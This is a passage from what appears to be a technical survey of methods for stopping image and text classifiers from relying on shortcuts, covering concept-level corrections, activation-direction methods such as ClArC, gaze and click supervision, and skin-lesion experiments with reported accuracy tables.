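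The masks are less reliable for shortcuts than for objects. In the larger version, Singla and colleagues confirmed that the maps stayed on the same feature for 96.5% of core units but only 86.8% of spurious ones. They trained their own models on the core masks instead and treated everything outside them as irrelevant. The core masks often miss part of the object, so this marks some core pixels as irrelevant, which is the error that hurt R4 most. It seems to have done little harm, since accuracy on clean images did not fall.

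The method can also miss shortcuts. It covers only five units per class, and Singla and Feizi found more spurious units ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher, so there are probably others further down. Its masks, like other masks, can't capture cues that have no location.

The workers' answers also depended on how the question defined "spurious". Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then classed a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without visible legs. The final version asked whether the feature was part of the object. Limbs are not spurious under this definition, but a flame is spurious for the class "matchstick", even though it is reasonable evidence of a match when the stick is hard to see.

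## Marking concepts instead of pixels

A mask doesn't help against a shortcut that has no location of its own, such as the colour of the digits in ColorMNIST. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) trained a network on that dataset, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures but 23% on test pictures with different colours. When the network mistook a zero for a nine, the Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, where a person would also look, so the map didn't show that the network was using colour instead of shape.

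Some shortcuts of this kind are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in a picture's pixels. These traces are related to what the picture shows. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether networks use such links, the team recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings and gave each class a preferred setting. The more often a class's pictures had that setting, the more the compression of a test picture interfered with recognising its content. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, although the team had manipulated neither.

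The team reduced this sensitivity without any masks. Blurring, recolouring and greying pictures at random during training made a ResNet-50 less sensitive, and its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. For networks that were already trained, they added one linear layer and trained it to make the JPEG setting hard to predict from the network's output. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces, though it sometimes hurt networks that had not been very sensitive before. The second method requires each picture to be labelled with its JPEG setting, so someone must first identify JPEG compression as a possible problem.

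### Correcting a table of named concepts

If a model describes a picture in words before classifying it, a person can challenge one of the words. Stammer and colleagues built such a model with two parts. The first divides a scene into objects and fills in a table with each object's shape, size, material, colour and position. The second classifies the scene from the table alone, and integrated gradients show which entries it relied on.

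They tested it on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in training the large cube is always grey. Scenes in the second contain a small sphere and a small metal cube, and in training the sphere is always metal. Scenes in the third contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, and this class has no shortcut. At test time, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere in the second class can be rubber.

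Suppose the model classifies a training scene correctly, and the explanation highlights "large", "cube" and "grey" for one object and "large" and "cylinder" for another. The user responds that grey never matters. Software turns this correction into a mask with a 1 in the "grey" column for every object in all 9,000 training scenes, and RRR penalises the gradients on those entries. The rule has to be this narrow because a broader rule such as "ignore colour" would also remove the evidence for the third class.

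This one rule raised test accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, which implies that accuracy on the other two fell from about 96% to about 83%. The results varied a lot between runs, but the rule seems to have considerably reduced accuracy on those two classes. It also may not have removed the shortcut completely, because if each colour has its own column, a model can still recognise grey from the absence of all the other colours.

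A fuller correction, in which Stammer and colleagues supplied the true class rules as feedback, worked better and raised accuracy to 91.3%. Giving an ordinary convolutional network outlines of the relevant objects raised its accuracy only from 70.3% to 70.8%, though on a seven-class version of the dataset the gain was larger, from 84.5% to 89.3%. But the users in these experiments were simulated, and a real user who noticed a suspicious grey cube would know much less than the true rules.

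The approach also requires a model that can fill in the table. Stammer and colleagues trained that part beforehand on scenes with labelled objects. The vocabulary was fixed, so a user could not correct a shortcut that had no column in the table, such as the JPEG setting.

### Forbidding a prototype

Part-prototype networks learn their own concepts as image patches. For each class, the network stores a few prototypes, each matching a patch of a training picture, and it classifies a new picture by how closely its patches resemble the prototypes. The explanation is therefore a set of comparisons, such as "this wing looks like that wing".

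Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let a user go through the prototypes and forbid the bad ones. For each prototype, the user sees the training pictures that match it best. If it has latched onto a branch instead of a bird, the system cuts out the branch and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, $F_y$, for class $y$. Retraining then adds this penalty:

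$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\;f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

Here $P_y$ is the set of prototypes of class $y$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\mathrm{act}$ measures how similar a prototype is to a forbidden patch. The penalty stays in place in later rounds, so the network can't easily relearn the branch. A second term lowers the loss when prototypes stay close to patches the user wants to keep.

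One correction can apply to many pictures. Bontempelli and colleagues took five bird species and put a coloured square at a random position in the training pictures of three of them. Forbidding three patches, one per square, restored the test score to that of a network trained without squares. A competing method, which penalises prototypes for matching masked pixels, did not improve the score with three masks and still fell short with masks on every training picture. More tuning might have helped, since Bontempelli and colleagues kept the penalty strength from the method's original paper after other values gave inconsistent results.

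Real backgrounds were harder. On five species whose classification depended heavily on the background, the average F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) rose from 0.56 to 0.62. For one class, after the user forbade a tree branch, the model switched to using a chain that also appeared in the pictures, and the user had to forbid that as well. The procedure ended when the user found nothing more to object to, which doesn't show that no shortcut was left.

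Prototypes are also a poor way to correct a network's reliance on colour or texture. A prototype that shows a patch of a grey cube doesn't reveal whether the network matches the cube's colour or its edges, and forbidding the patch discourages both.

### Finding a direction for the shortcut

A third approach works on ordinary networks and requires only a yes/no label for whether each picture contains the shortcut. Each layer of the network represents a picture as a list of numbers, called activations, which you can think of as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If adding a watermark moves every picture's point in roughly the same direction, that direction can represent the watermark.

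There are several ways to estimate it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, trained a linear classifier to separate activations with the artefact from activations without it, and used its weights as the direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found that such weights often point the wrong way. They recommend

$$h=\sum_{x}\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t_x-\bar t\,\big)$$

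where $a(x)$ is the picture's activations, $t_x$ is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 otherwise, and bars denote averages. This works out to a multiple of the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

A layer with two neurons shows why the choice of direction matters. Suppose a watermark raises the first neuron by 1 and leaves the second alone, while the picture's brightness moves both up and down together. A classifier detects the watermark best by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which cancels the brightness, so its weights point along (1, −1). The difference in averages gives (1, 0), the watermark's actual effect. If the network's output is the sum of the two neurons, its gradient is (1, 1), which has no component along (1, −1). A penalty on the classifier's direction would therefore be zero even though the watermark raises the output by 1. Dreyer and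 colleagues added artefacts to pictures and measured the real change in activations of one network. The directions from differences in averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change (1 is a perfect match), compared with below 0.6 for the classifiers' directions.

### Removing or penalising the direction

Anders and colleagues call their framework ClArC (class artifact compensation). One version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. It inserts a step into the network that replaces the activations $a$ with

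$$a - v\,v^{\top}(a-z)$$

where $v$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of clean pictures. With $v=(1,0)$ and $z=(1,4)$, a watermarked picture at (3, 5) moves to (1, 5). Every picture ends up with the same value along $v$, so later layers can't tell from that direction whether there was a watermark.

The other version, A-ClArC, adds the artefact to pictures or activations of all classes during further training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. Anders and colleagues used it on artefacts they had found in ImageNet, such as mannequin heads in pictures of stoles. Accuracy held up well when they added the artefact's direction to all the test activations. But this test only shows that the network ignores the direction, which may not represent the artefact. Attributions on a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas did not fall as they should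 have, probably because the direction had failed to capture the pattern.

RR-ClArC, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, applies the idea of RRR to the direction. Let $g$ be the part of the network that turns the activations into an output. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a\, g(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

The RR-ClArC penalty is zero when a small step along the concept direction $h$ leaves the output unchanged. Like RRR, it controls the output's slope only at the training examples. The layers below the one where $h$ is defined must stay frozen so that $h$ keeps representing the same concept during training, which also saves computation. On one network, RR-ClArC added about 20% to training time and RRR about 73%.

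Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on two shortcuts. The first was a timestamp they had inserted into ImageNet pictures of one class, tench, a kind of fish. The second occurs naturally in photographs of celebrities, where people wearing collars are rarely blonde. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on test pictures that contain the timestamp or a collar.

| Method | Timestamp: VGG-16 | Timestamp: ResNet-18 | Timestamp: EfficientNet | Collar: VGG-16 | Collar: ResNet-18 | Collar: EfficientNet |
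|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.5 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 82.8 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| RRR | 49.6 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 62.6 | 61.7 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 64.4 | 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 60.9 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 90.4 | 62.9 | 60.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 62.6 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 92.6 | 75.3 | 77.6 |

RR-ClArC does best or ties for best in every column. On collars, which people can outline, it beats RRR by at most two points, and with EfficientNet it lowered accuracy on the clean test set from 96.6% to 92.0%. The case for directions is much stronger when a mask would have to cover the whole image. In another test, the team brightened some of one age group's hand X-rays in the training set and every X-ray in a test set. RRR left VGG-16's accuracy on that test set unchanged at 49.8%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%.

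The penalty can also apply to a single class. A model can use a timestamp as a shortcut for predicting "tench", but timestamps are related to the evidence for "digital clock". P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced accuracy on clocks and similar classes, whereas RR-ClArC preserved it when the penalty covered only the tench output.

### Directions that carry other information

P-ClArC assumes that nothing else the network needs lies along the shortcut's direction. This assumption can fail badly. When the shortcut was collars, P-ClArC cut VGG-16's accuracy on the clean test set from 93.7% to 56.6%.

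In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem using the example of a horse classifier that relies on the striped hurdles in show-jumping pictures. Removing the direction that represents hurdles may also remove information about stripes, which the network needs to tell a zebra from a horse. They measured the damage on computer-drawn birds, with ten background objects that appeared only in one class during training. Removing the directions for all ten objects from a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%.

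Their remedy is to apply the correction only when it seems necessary, for instance when the network predicts the class associated with the artefact or a separate detector finds the artefact in the picture. In the example with ten objects, the first condition brought clean accuracy back to 93.3%. However, the correction does not always remove the shortcut. In another test, a green box made the networks predict the wrong class. Conditional correction with a detector raised ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, but no version of the correction improved the accuracy of VGG-16 or EfficientNet, which scored 27.3% and 6.1% without it.

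Whether information is useful also depends on the task. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to compression traces were better at detecting AI-generated images, so removing that sensitivity would make them worse detectors.

None of this helps with a shortcut nobody has thought of, because estimating a direction requires examples that someone has already sorted. Anders and colleagues partly automate the search by grouping pictures with similar attributions and looking for groups that differ from the rest, but a person still has to interpret them. For swimming trunks, the two most distinctive groups were good pictures of trunks, and only the third, of bare male torsos, looked like a shortcut.

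### Letting other models supply the concepts

Language and vision-language models can now do much of the naming and outlining. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses them to correct trained vision transformers. GPT-4o-mini lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. GroundedSAM searches 30 pictures of the class for each concept, and the method discards any concept found in too few. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes. GroundedSAM then outlines the concepts in three training pictures per class, 1,500 in total, and the outlines together form a region $S$ of relevant patches.

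The attributions $\Phi_p$ come from an explainer that passes the class score backwards through the transformer, and they lie between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning minimises

$$-\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\log\Phi_p\;-\;\frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in \bar S}\log(1-\Phi_p)$$

where $\bar S$ is everything outside the concepts. A further term keeps the network confident in its own predictions, since accuracy falls without it.

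The table shows results for one transformer, ViT-B, including a version that used outlines of the whole object instead. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that standard models get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 | 35.5 |
| Whole-object outlines | 80.3 | 24.1 | 41.7 | 36.0 |
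| Concept outlines | 82.6 | 26.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

Most of the improvement on the harder photographs also appears with whole-object outlines. The extra two points on ImageNet-A are doubtful, because the concept version scores 24.1% in another of the paper's comparisons, the same as whole objects in this one. The clearer advantage of concepts is that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures doesn't fall. In the other comparison, removing the reward for attribution inside the concepts made no difference on ImageNet-A, while removing the penalty for attribution outside them cut accuracy to 19.1%. So the benefit there came from penalizing attribution to the irrelevant region, as in RRR. Accuracy also improved on classes left out of fine-tuning, which suggests that the network learned to rely less on backgrounds in general.

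The method still produces a mask of pixels, so it can't train a network to ignore colour or compression. GroundedSAM also tends to miss very small parts, and it can't outline a concept like a lion's "aggressive behaviour". For specialised fields such as medical imaging, Elisha and colleagues recommend that experts curate the lists of concepts.

Someone also has to decide which concepts are legitimate. Elisha and colleagues give water as useful context for recognising a duck, but in the Waterbirds dataset water is the shortcut. A language model can list water as a concept associated with ducks, but only a person who knows where the classifier will be used can judge whether it should rely on water.

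## Eye-tracking data as supervision for attention

Most of the marks described so far require extra work, and eye tracking could avoid much of it. A radiologist has to look at an X-ray anyway, and a camera below the screen can record where they look. If people look at what matters for their decision, the recording shows the core features, and the places they ignore can serve as the marked region of a mask.

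### From fixations to a training target

An eye tracker measures the position of a person's gaze many times a second. Software picks out the fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and drops the quick jumps between them. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) then place a Gaussian (a bell-shaped bump) on each fixation, with a height proportional to the fixation's duration and a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. The blur allows for measurement errors, which averaged 0.44 degrees in the main part of their data. The last step is to sum these values over each unit the model works with, such as an image patch for a vision transformer. For text, the unit is a word, and its value is the time readers spent on it.

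Suppose an X-ray consists of four patches in a row, with a hospital's tag in the fourth. A radiologist looks at the first patch for 0.3 seconds and the second for 0.6 seconds, then glances at the tag for 0.1 seconds. If the Gaussian's standard deviation is half a patch, each fixation adds its full duration to its own patch, 13.5% of that to each neighbour and almost nothing further away. The heat in the four patches is 0.38, 0.64, 0.095 and 0.10. Dividing by the total gives the target distribution $p = (0.31, 0.53, 0.08, 0.08)$.

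A common loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the model's own distribution $q$ over the patches:

$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A model that relies on the tag, with $q = (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6)$, has a loss of 0.69. Shifting its attention to $(0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1)$ cuts the loss to 0.005. But a model that almost ignores the tag, with $q = (0.36, 0.55, 0.089, 0.001)$, has a loss of 0.28. Because of one short glance at the tag, training pushes the model to keep some attention there. RRR with a mask over the tag would push that attention towards zero.

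The distribution $q$ can come from the model's attention weights or from an explainer such as Grad-CAM. Matching attention weights is the weaker choice, since they may only weakly reflect what the model depends on. Another approach, which needs no divergence, is to blank the patches that nobody looked at. One can also give the network a second output that predicts the gaze, but this doesn't constrain the diagnosis directly, because the network could predict the gaze from the lungs and the disease from the tag.

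### Whether people look at what matters

REFLACX allows a direct check of how well gaze matches the location of abnormalities. It contains 3,032 gaze recordings of five radiologists reading 2,616 chest X-rays. The radiologists dictated a report while the tracker ran, and afterwards drew ellipses around the abnormalities. On the 96 X-rays used for the check, the correlation between the gaze heat map and the ellipses averaged 0.38. A map of where radiologists look on *any* chest X-ray, adjusted only for the position of the chest, reached 0.33. So most of the agreement arises because abnormalities tend to be in the places radiologists always check.

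Radiologists search an X-ray before they find an abnormality, so a heat map of their gaze mixes fixations from searching with fixations on the abnormality. On a healthy X-ray, all the fixations come from searching. Timing can help separate the two kinds, since the radiologists' fixations were most likely to fall on an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before they mentioned it. Using this timing requires a dictated report as well as an eye tracker.

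People also see things without looking straight at them. *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2022) cites research in which expert radiologists took in a wider area at once than novices did, and located possible lesions with a quick look at the whole image. A region without fixations may therefore have contributed to the diagnosis. It may also contain something the radiologist missed, in which case a gaze mask would train the model to ignore it.

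Shortcuts that experts have good reason to look at are a worse problem. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes chest drains as a typical shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung, because drains are part of the treatment. Radiologists report such devices, and REFLACX has a label for them. Gaze on a drain would mark the shortcut as relevant. Anything surprising in a picture that draws the eye can have the same effect.

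Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, tested how closely a model's reasoning should follow human gaze. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched detailed pictures. For each trial, a large model wrote a chain of reasoning that tied each step to a place in the picture, and they trained a smaller vision-language model on these chains. In one version, the large model had to write a step for each fixation. In another, it could skip fixations and add places of its own. As a control, they swapped fixations between trials.

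The table shows accuracy across six benchmarks. "Alignment" measures how much better the locations chosen by the model predict human fixations than a uniform guess does, in bits per fixation. Using half of the people's fixations to predict the other half's gives a score of 1.97. The last two columns show results after further training with reinforcement learning, which used no gaze data and mainly rewarded correct answers.

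| Use of gaze | Accuracy (%) | Alignment | Accuracy after further training (%) | Alignment after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every fixation, swapped between trials | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Selected fixations only | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Fixations as suggestions | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

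The model trained on every fixation learned to look where people look, but it was no more accurate than the model trained on fixations from other trials. Having to justify every fixation probably produces poor reasoning, whatever the fixations are. Treating the fixations as suggestions gave a gain of about one point, which disappeared after the further training, although the model still looked in more human-like places. Sarch and colleagues point out that a person may look at something to rule it out, or look back at it to avoid having to remember it, and a model doesn't share the limits of human memory.

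### Gaze in radiology

Radiology has most of the gaze datasets because expert annotation is expensive there. Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking*, recorded one radiologist reading 1,083 chest X-rays, split evenly between healthy patients, pneumonia and heart failure. Giving a network the sequence of gaze maps as an extra input raised its AUC by 4%, but this requires a radiologist to look at each new X-ray. The gaze also partly reveals the diagnosis, since this radiologist made significantly more fixations on diseased patients' X-rays. When the team used gaze only in training, as a second prediction task, the AUC stayed about the same.

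Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2021), in *Observational Supervision for Medical Image Classification using Gaze Data*, compared several ways of using gaze data in three tasks. For collapsed lungs, they recorded three radiologists' gaze on 1,170 X-rays and tested on 4,607 others. For brain metastases, they recorded gaze on 2,794 MRI slices from only 16 cases. The third task used the X-rays of Karargyris and colleagues. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over ten runs.

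| Training | Collapsed lung | Any chest abnormality | Brain metastasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 81.5 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Matching heat maps to gaze | 78.9 | 83.1 | 77.6 |
| Matching class activation maps to gaze | 78.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 |
| Predicting gaze as a second task | 83.0 | 84.3 | 80.8 |

Both matching methods did worse on every task than using no gaze data. *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, had proposed one of them, which matches class activation maps (a forerunner of Grad-CAM) to gaze. The approach that worked best constrains the model least. It adds a second task, which is to predict a simple property of the gaze, such as the longest time spent on any one area.

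Such properties carry information about the diagnosis. For example, the experts visited fewer separate regions when an image was abnormal. Saab and colleagues also trained networks on labels they had guessed from gaze statistics, and these networks came within about five points of those trained on real labels. The second task may therefore help by providing a richer label, while doing little to steer the network away from shortcuts. There is some evidence of steering for collapsed lungs, where the network's activation maps overlapped the abnormality 20% more often.

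*Follow My Eye* (2022) has a more favourable result for matching. Its networks seemed to overfit less when 100 of the 400 training images had gaze maps. But when Ma and colleagues retrained this method on mammograms, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.3% to 86.7% and lowered the larger ResNet-50's from 91.6% to 90.4%.

EG-ViT uses gaze to mask image patches. It reduces the gaze heat map to a 14-by-14 grid, keeps the 49 patches with the most heat and sets the other 147 to zero. On mammograms read by one radiologist, accuracy rose from 83.1% for an ordinary transformer to 92.8%. If the test set was a fifth of the 416 samples, as the paper's split implies, the gain is eight images, and a ResNet-50 without gaze is only one image behind EG-ViT. The shape of the mask also mattered. Keeping a 7-by-7 block around the hottest cell, also 49 patches, gave 79.5%, below the ordinary transformer.

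In their title, Ma and colleagues present EG-ViT as a way to rectify shortcut learning, but their evidence comes from Grad-CAM maps. They inspected the maps for all 410 mammograms by eye and judged that 264 had improved. They had no test images with misleading backgrounds. The shortcut could also return, because EG-ViT adds the original patches back just before the last layer to preserve information about the whole image. The last layer can therefore use a tag in the corner that was hidden from the early layers.

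Radiologists also differ in where they look. *GazeGNN* (2023), a paper on another gaze-based classifier, warns that these differences could make models trained to match gaze less robust. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of combining readers' gaze. Eight experts had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times. The researchers blacked out whatever a reader had not viewed, trained whole networks on these images, and then retrained only the final classifier on complete X-rays. A single reader's gaze left about 21% of the image visible, and the visible areas of two readers overlapped by 0.41 (shared area divided by combined area).

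Seven types of network were tested on 2,897 other X-rays, where the task was to grade lung disease from 0 to 3. Gaze from one reader raised the average F1 score by 1.9 points, which was not significant, while groups of three to eight readers raised it by 5.3 to 7.5 points. Combining readers also increased the number of masked training images, from about 700 to 5,685 with all eight, so the experiment can't separate the effect of varied readers from the effect of more data. The gains came from convolutional networks. One transformer barely changed with all eight readers, and the other got worse on all seven measures.

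Kittisut and colleagues also tested the networks on X-rays from other sources without retraining them, which few gaze studies do. On one collection, data from every group of readers raised the AUC, by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On the other, no group's data made a significant difference, and data from single readers lowered the AUC by 1.4 points on average. Some shortcuts may stop working at a different hospital while others still work, and nobody had identified which ones these networks used. The gains on the first collection are therefore encouraging but don't establish that masking removed a shortcut.

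Newer work uses gaze data to pretrain models that handle both X-rays and text. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) uses gaze only during pretraining, so its model needs no eye tracker afterwards. Gaze-X, from *Seeing through experts' eyes* (2026), was trained on over 30,000 key frames recorded from five radiologists and learned the order in which radiologists inspect an image. Recording this order could help separate searching from finding, which a single heat map mixes together.

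### Clicks in object recognition

The largest dataset of this kind for everyday objects consists of mouse clicks from ClickMe, a game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues introduced in 2019. Players select the parts of a picture that seem important for recognising the object. The game reveals those parts to a neural network, which tries to name the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that players click on it. Like the human maps behind HINT, clicks avoid some of the problems with gaze, because players choose them deliberately and don't have to click on a place just to check it.

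Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used ClickMe maps for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. They compared 84 trained networks with people, scoring each network by the rank correlation between its input gradients and the human maps, divided by the agreement among people. The best network reached only 38%, and among the most accurate networks, higher accuracy went with lower agreement. Some of any agreement arises simply because objects tend to be near the middle of a picture, and only half of the networks scored higher than a single average ClickMe map.

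The neural harmonizer penalizes the difference between the network's input gradients and the human map. It rescales both maps to the same mean and spread, keeps only the above-average values and compares them at several resolutions. Rescaling avoids having to choose a target size for the gradients. For a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%.

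Agreement had to rise because the network was trained on it, so a separate experiment is better evidence that the network's behaviour changed. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures in which only some of the important pixels were visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonized transformer's accuracy improved in a pattern closer to people's than the ordinary transformer's did, although it had not been trained on this task. The accuracy gain on ImageNet's validation pictures is weak evidence about whether the network uses shortcuts.

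*Gaze-Guided Learning* (2025) introduced Gaze-CIFAR-10, a dataset of real gaze data for object recognition, and a network that combines gaze with the image. The stated aim was to reduce shortcut learning.

### Reading times as targets for text

In *Sequence Classification with Human Attention* (2018), Barrett, Bingel and colleagues trained a recurrent network's attention weights to follow how long readers spend on each word. The gaze data came from existing recordings of people reading other texts, so the task itself needed no new recordings. The method improved detection of sentiment, grammatical errors and abusive language. In *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention* (2020), Sood, Tannert and colleagues trained a model to predict reading times for new sentences and fed its predictions into the attention layer of another network. On a paraphrasing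 task, this beat the previous best score by more than 10%.

Both results come from ordinary benchmarks, so they too provide little evidence about shortcuts. Reading time is also a doubtful measure of relevance. Readers linger on long and rare words and often skip short ones, so they may spend little time on "not" in a film review even though it reverses the verdict.

### A game in which copying fails

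The clearest test with a known shortcut comes from imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying recordings of a person. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem, called causal confusion, with a car that has a brake light on its dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver brakes, so a model can learn to brake in response to the light instead of the traffic.

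GABRIL builds its target for video frame $i$ from the gaze position $(x, y)$ in that frame and in the $k$ frames before and after it:

$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\;\mathcal N\big((x_{i+j},\,y_{i+j}),\;\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big)$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is a Gaussian and $\gamma$ sets its width. Since $\alpha$ is 0.7 for the games, gaze one frame away is weighted by 0.7 and gaze two frames away by 0.49. Because $\beta$ is slightly below 1, the Gaussians also get wider with distance in time. Gaze from past frames represents what the player remembers, and gaze from future frames represents objects that are about to matter. The loss is the squared difference between this map, scaled to between 0 and 1, and a map of the activity in the network's last convolutional layer at each location.

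The team recorded 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games. They did not use *Atari-HEAD* (2019), an older set of recordings from 20 games, because models trained on it by plain imitation scored poorly. In a confounded version of each game, an indicator on the screen shows the previous action. Players tend to repeat their last action, so a model can predict the next one from the indicator, but it then plays badly on its own.

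GABRIL improved on plain imitation by an average of 27.1% in the confounded games, compared with 12.8% for the best competing method that also adds a loss term. It also improved on plain imitation by 13.0% in the normal games, so some of the benefit is probably unrelated to the indicator. GABRIL only partly corrected the confounding. In Demon Attack, adding the indicator lowered plain imitation's score from 734 to 263, and GABRIL raised it to 437. In Road Runner and Up'n Down, GABRIL made almost no difference.

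Banayeeanzade and colleagues justify the method with a proof that assumes gaze doesn't depend on confounding features. They acknowledge that even experts get distracted, and they discarded recordings in which the player was distracted or performed poorly. The Atari indicator suits the assumption well because a player has no reason to look at it, but a chest drain violates the assumption.

They also trained models to drive in a simulator, using 200 demonstrations of ten tasks chosen for their risk of causal confusion. GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on routes from the training set and by 8.5% on new routes with different weather and lighting. The similar gains suggest that the benefit carries over to new conditions. However, only one model was trained per method, so some of the improvement could be chance.

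## Skin-lesion and chest X-ray models

Researchers planted most of the shortcuts described so far. Medical images are a more demanding test of masks because they contain shortcuts that arose in ordinary clinical work, and a model that relies on one can harm patients.

### Coloured patches beside harmless lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes photographs of skin lesions with diagnoses. Rieger and colleagues used a collection of 19,372 harmless lesions and 2,282 cancers. About half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers do.

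The masks for these patches were generated by software rather than drawn by hand. The software divided each photograph into regions of similar colour and marked those whose average colour differed strongly from typical light skin. This works because a patch usually forms its own region, but on dark skin the same rule would presumably mark the skin itself.

In this collection, a patch indicates that the lesion is harmless, and the absence of one raises the chance of cancer from about 11% to 19%. A network that has learned this shortcut will therefore overestimate the chance of cancer wherever patches aren't used.

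Rieger and colleagues retrained the last layers of a large pretrained network (VGG-16) and tested it on photographs without patches and on all photographs.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| No correction, patched photographs left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
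| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but leaving the patched photographs out of training achieved about half of its gain without any masks. RRR did much worse than no correction. Memory limits forced the team to train it with small batches and a low learning rate, and they couldn't search widely for better settings, so its poor result is weak evidence against RRR.

The network trained without patched photographs still had a higher AUC when the test included them, so patched lesions are probably easier to classify for some reason other than the patch itself. Heo and colleagues suggest the reason is scale. These lesions consistently look smaller in the picture, and masking the patch does not change that.

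### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

Heo and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on the same collection and reported accuracy for each group. In the table, the "balance" column is the average of the accuracies on unpatched harmless lesions and on cancers. The worst group can differ from run to run, so the average worst-group accuracy can be lower than the average accuracy of any single group.

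| Training method | Harmless, no patch (%) | Harmless, patch (%) | Cancer (%) | Balance (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 55.9 |
| RRR | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 | 60.9 |
| Projected descent | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 | 64.2 |
| Projected descent + RRR | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 67.5 |
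| Interval bounds + RRR | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 | 65.2 |

Every correction reduced false alarms on unpatched harmless lesions but also made the network miss more cancers. This would be expected if the network had merely stopped treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer. It would then rate all unpatched lesions, including the cancers, as less likely to be cancerous, even if it had learned nothing new about lesions.

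The balance column supports this reading. It stays between 65% and 70%, and the gain of about two points for projected descent plus RRR is smaller than the spread between runs for either group. Worst-group accuracy rises by almost 12 points with the same method, mainly because the errors are distributed more evenly.

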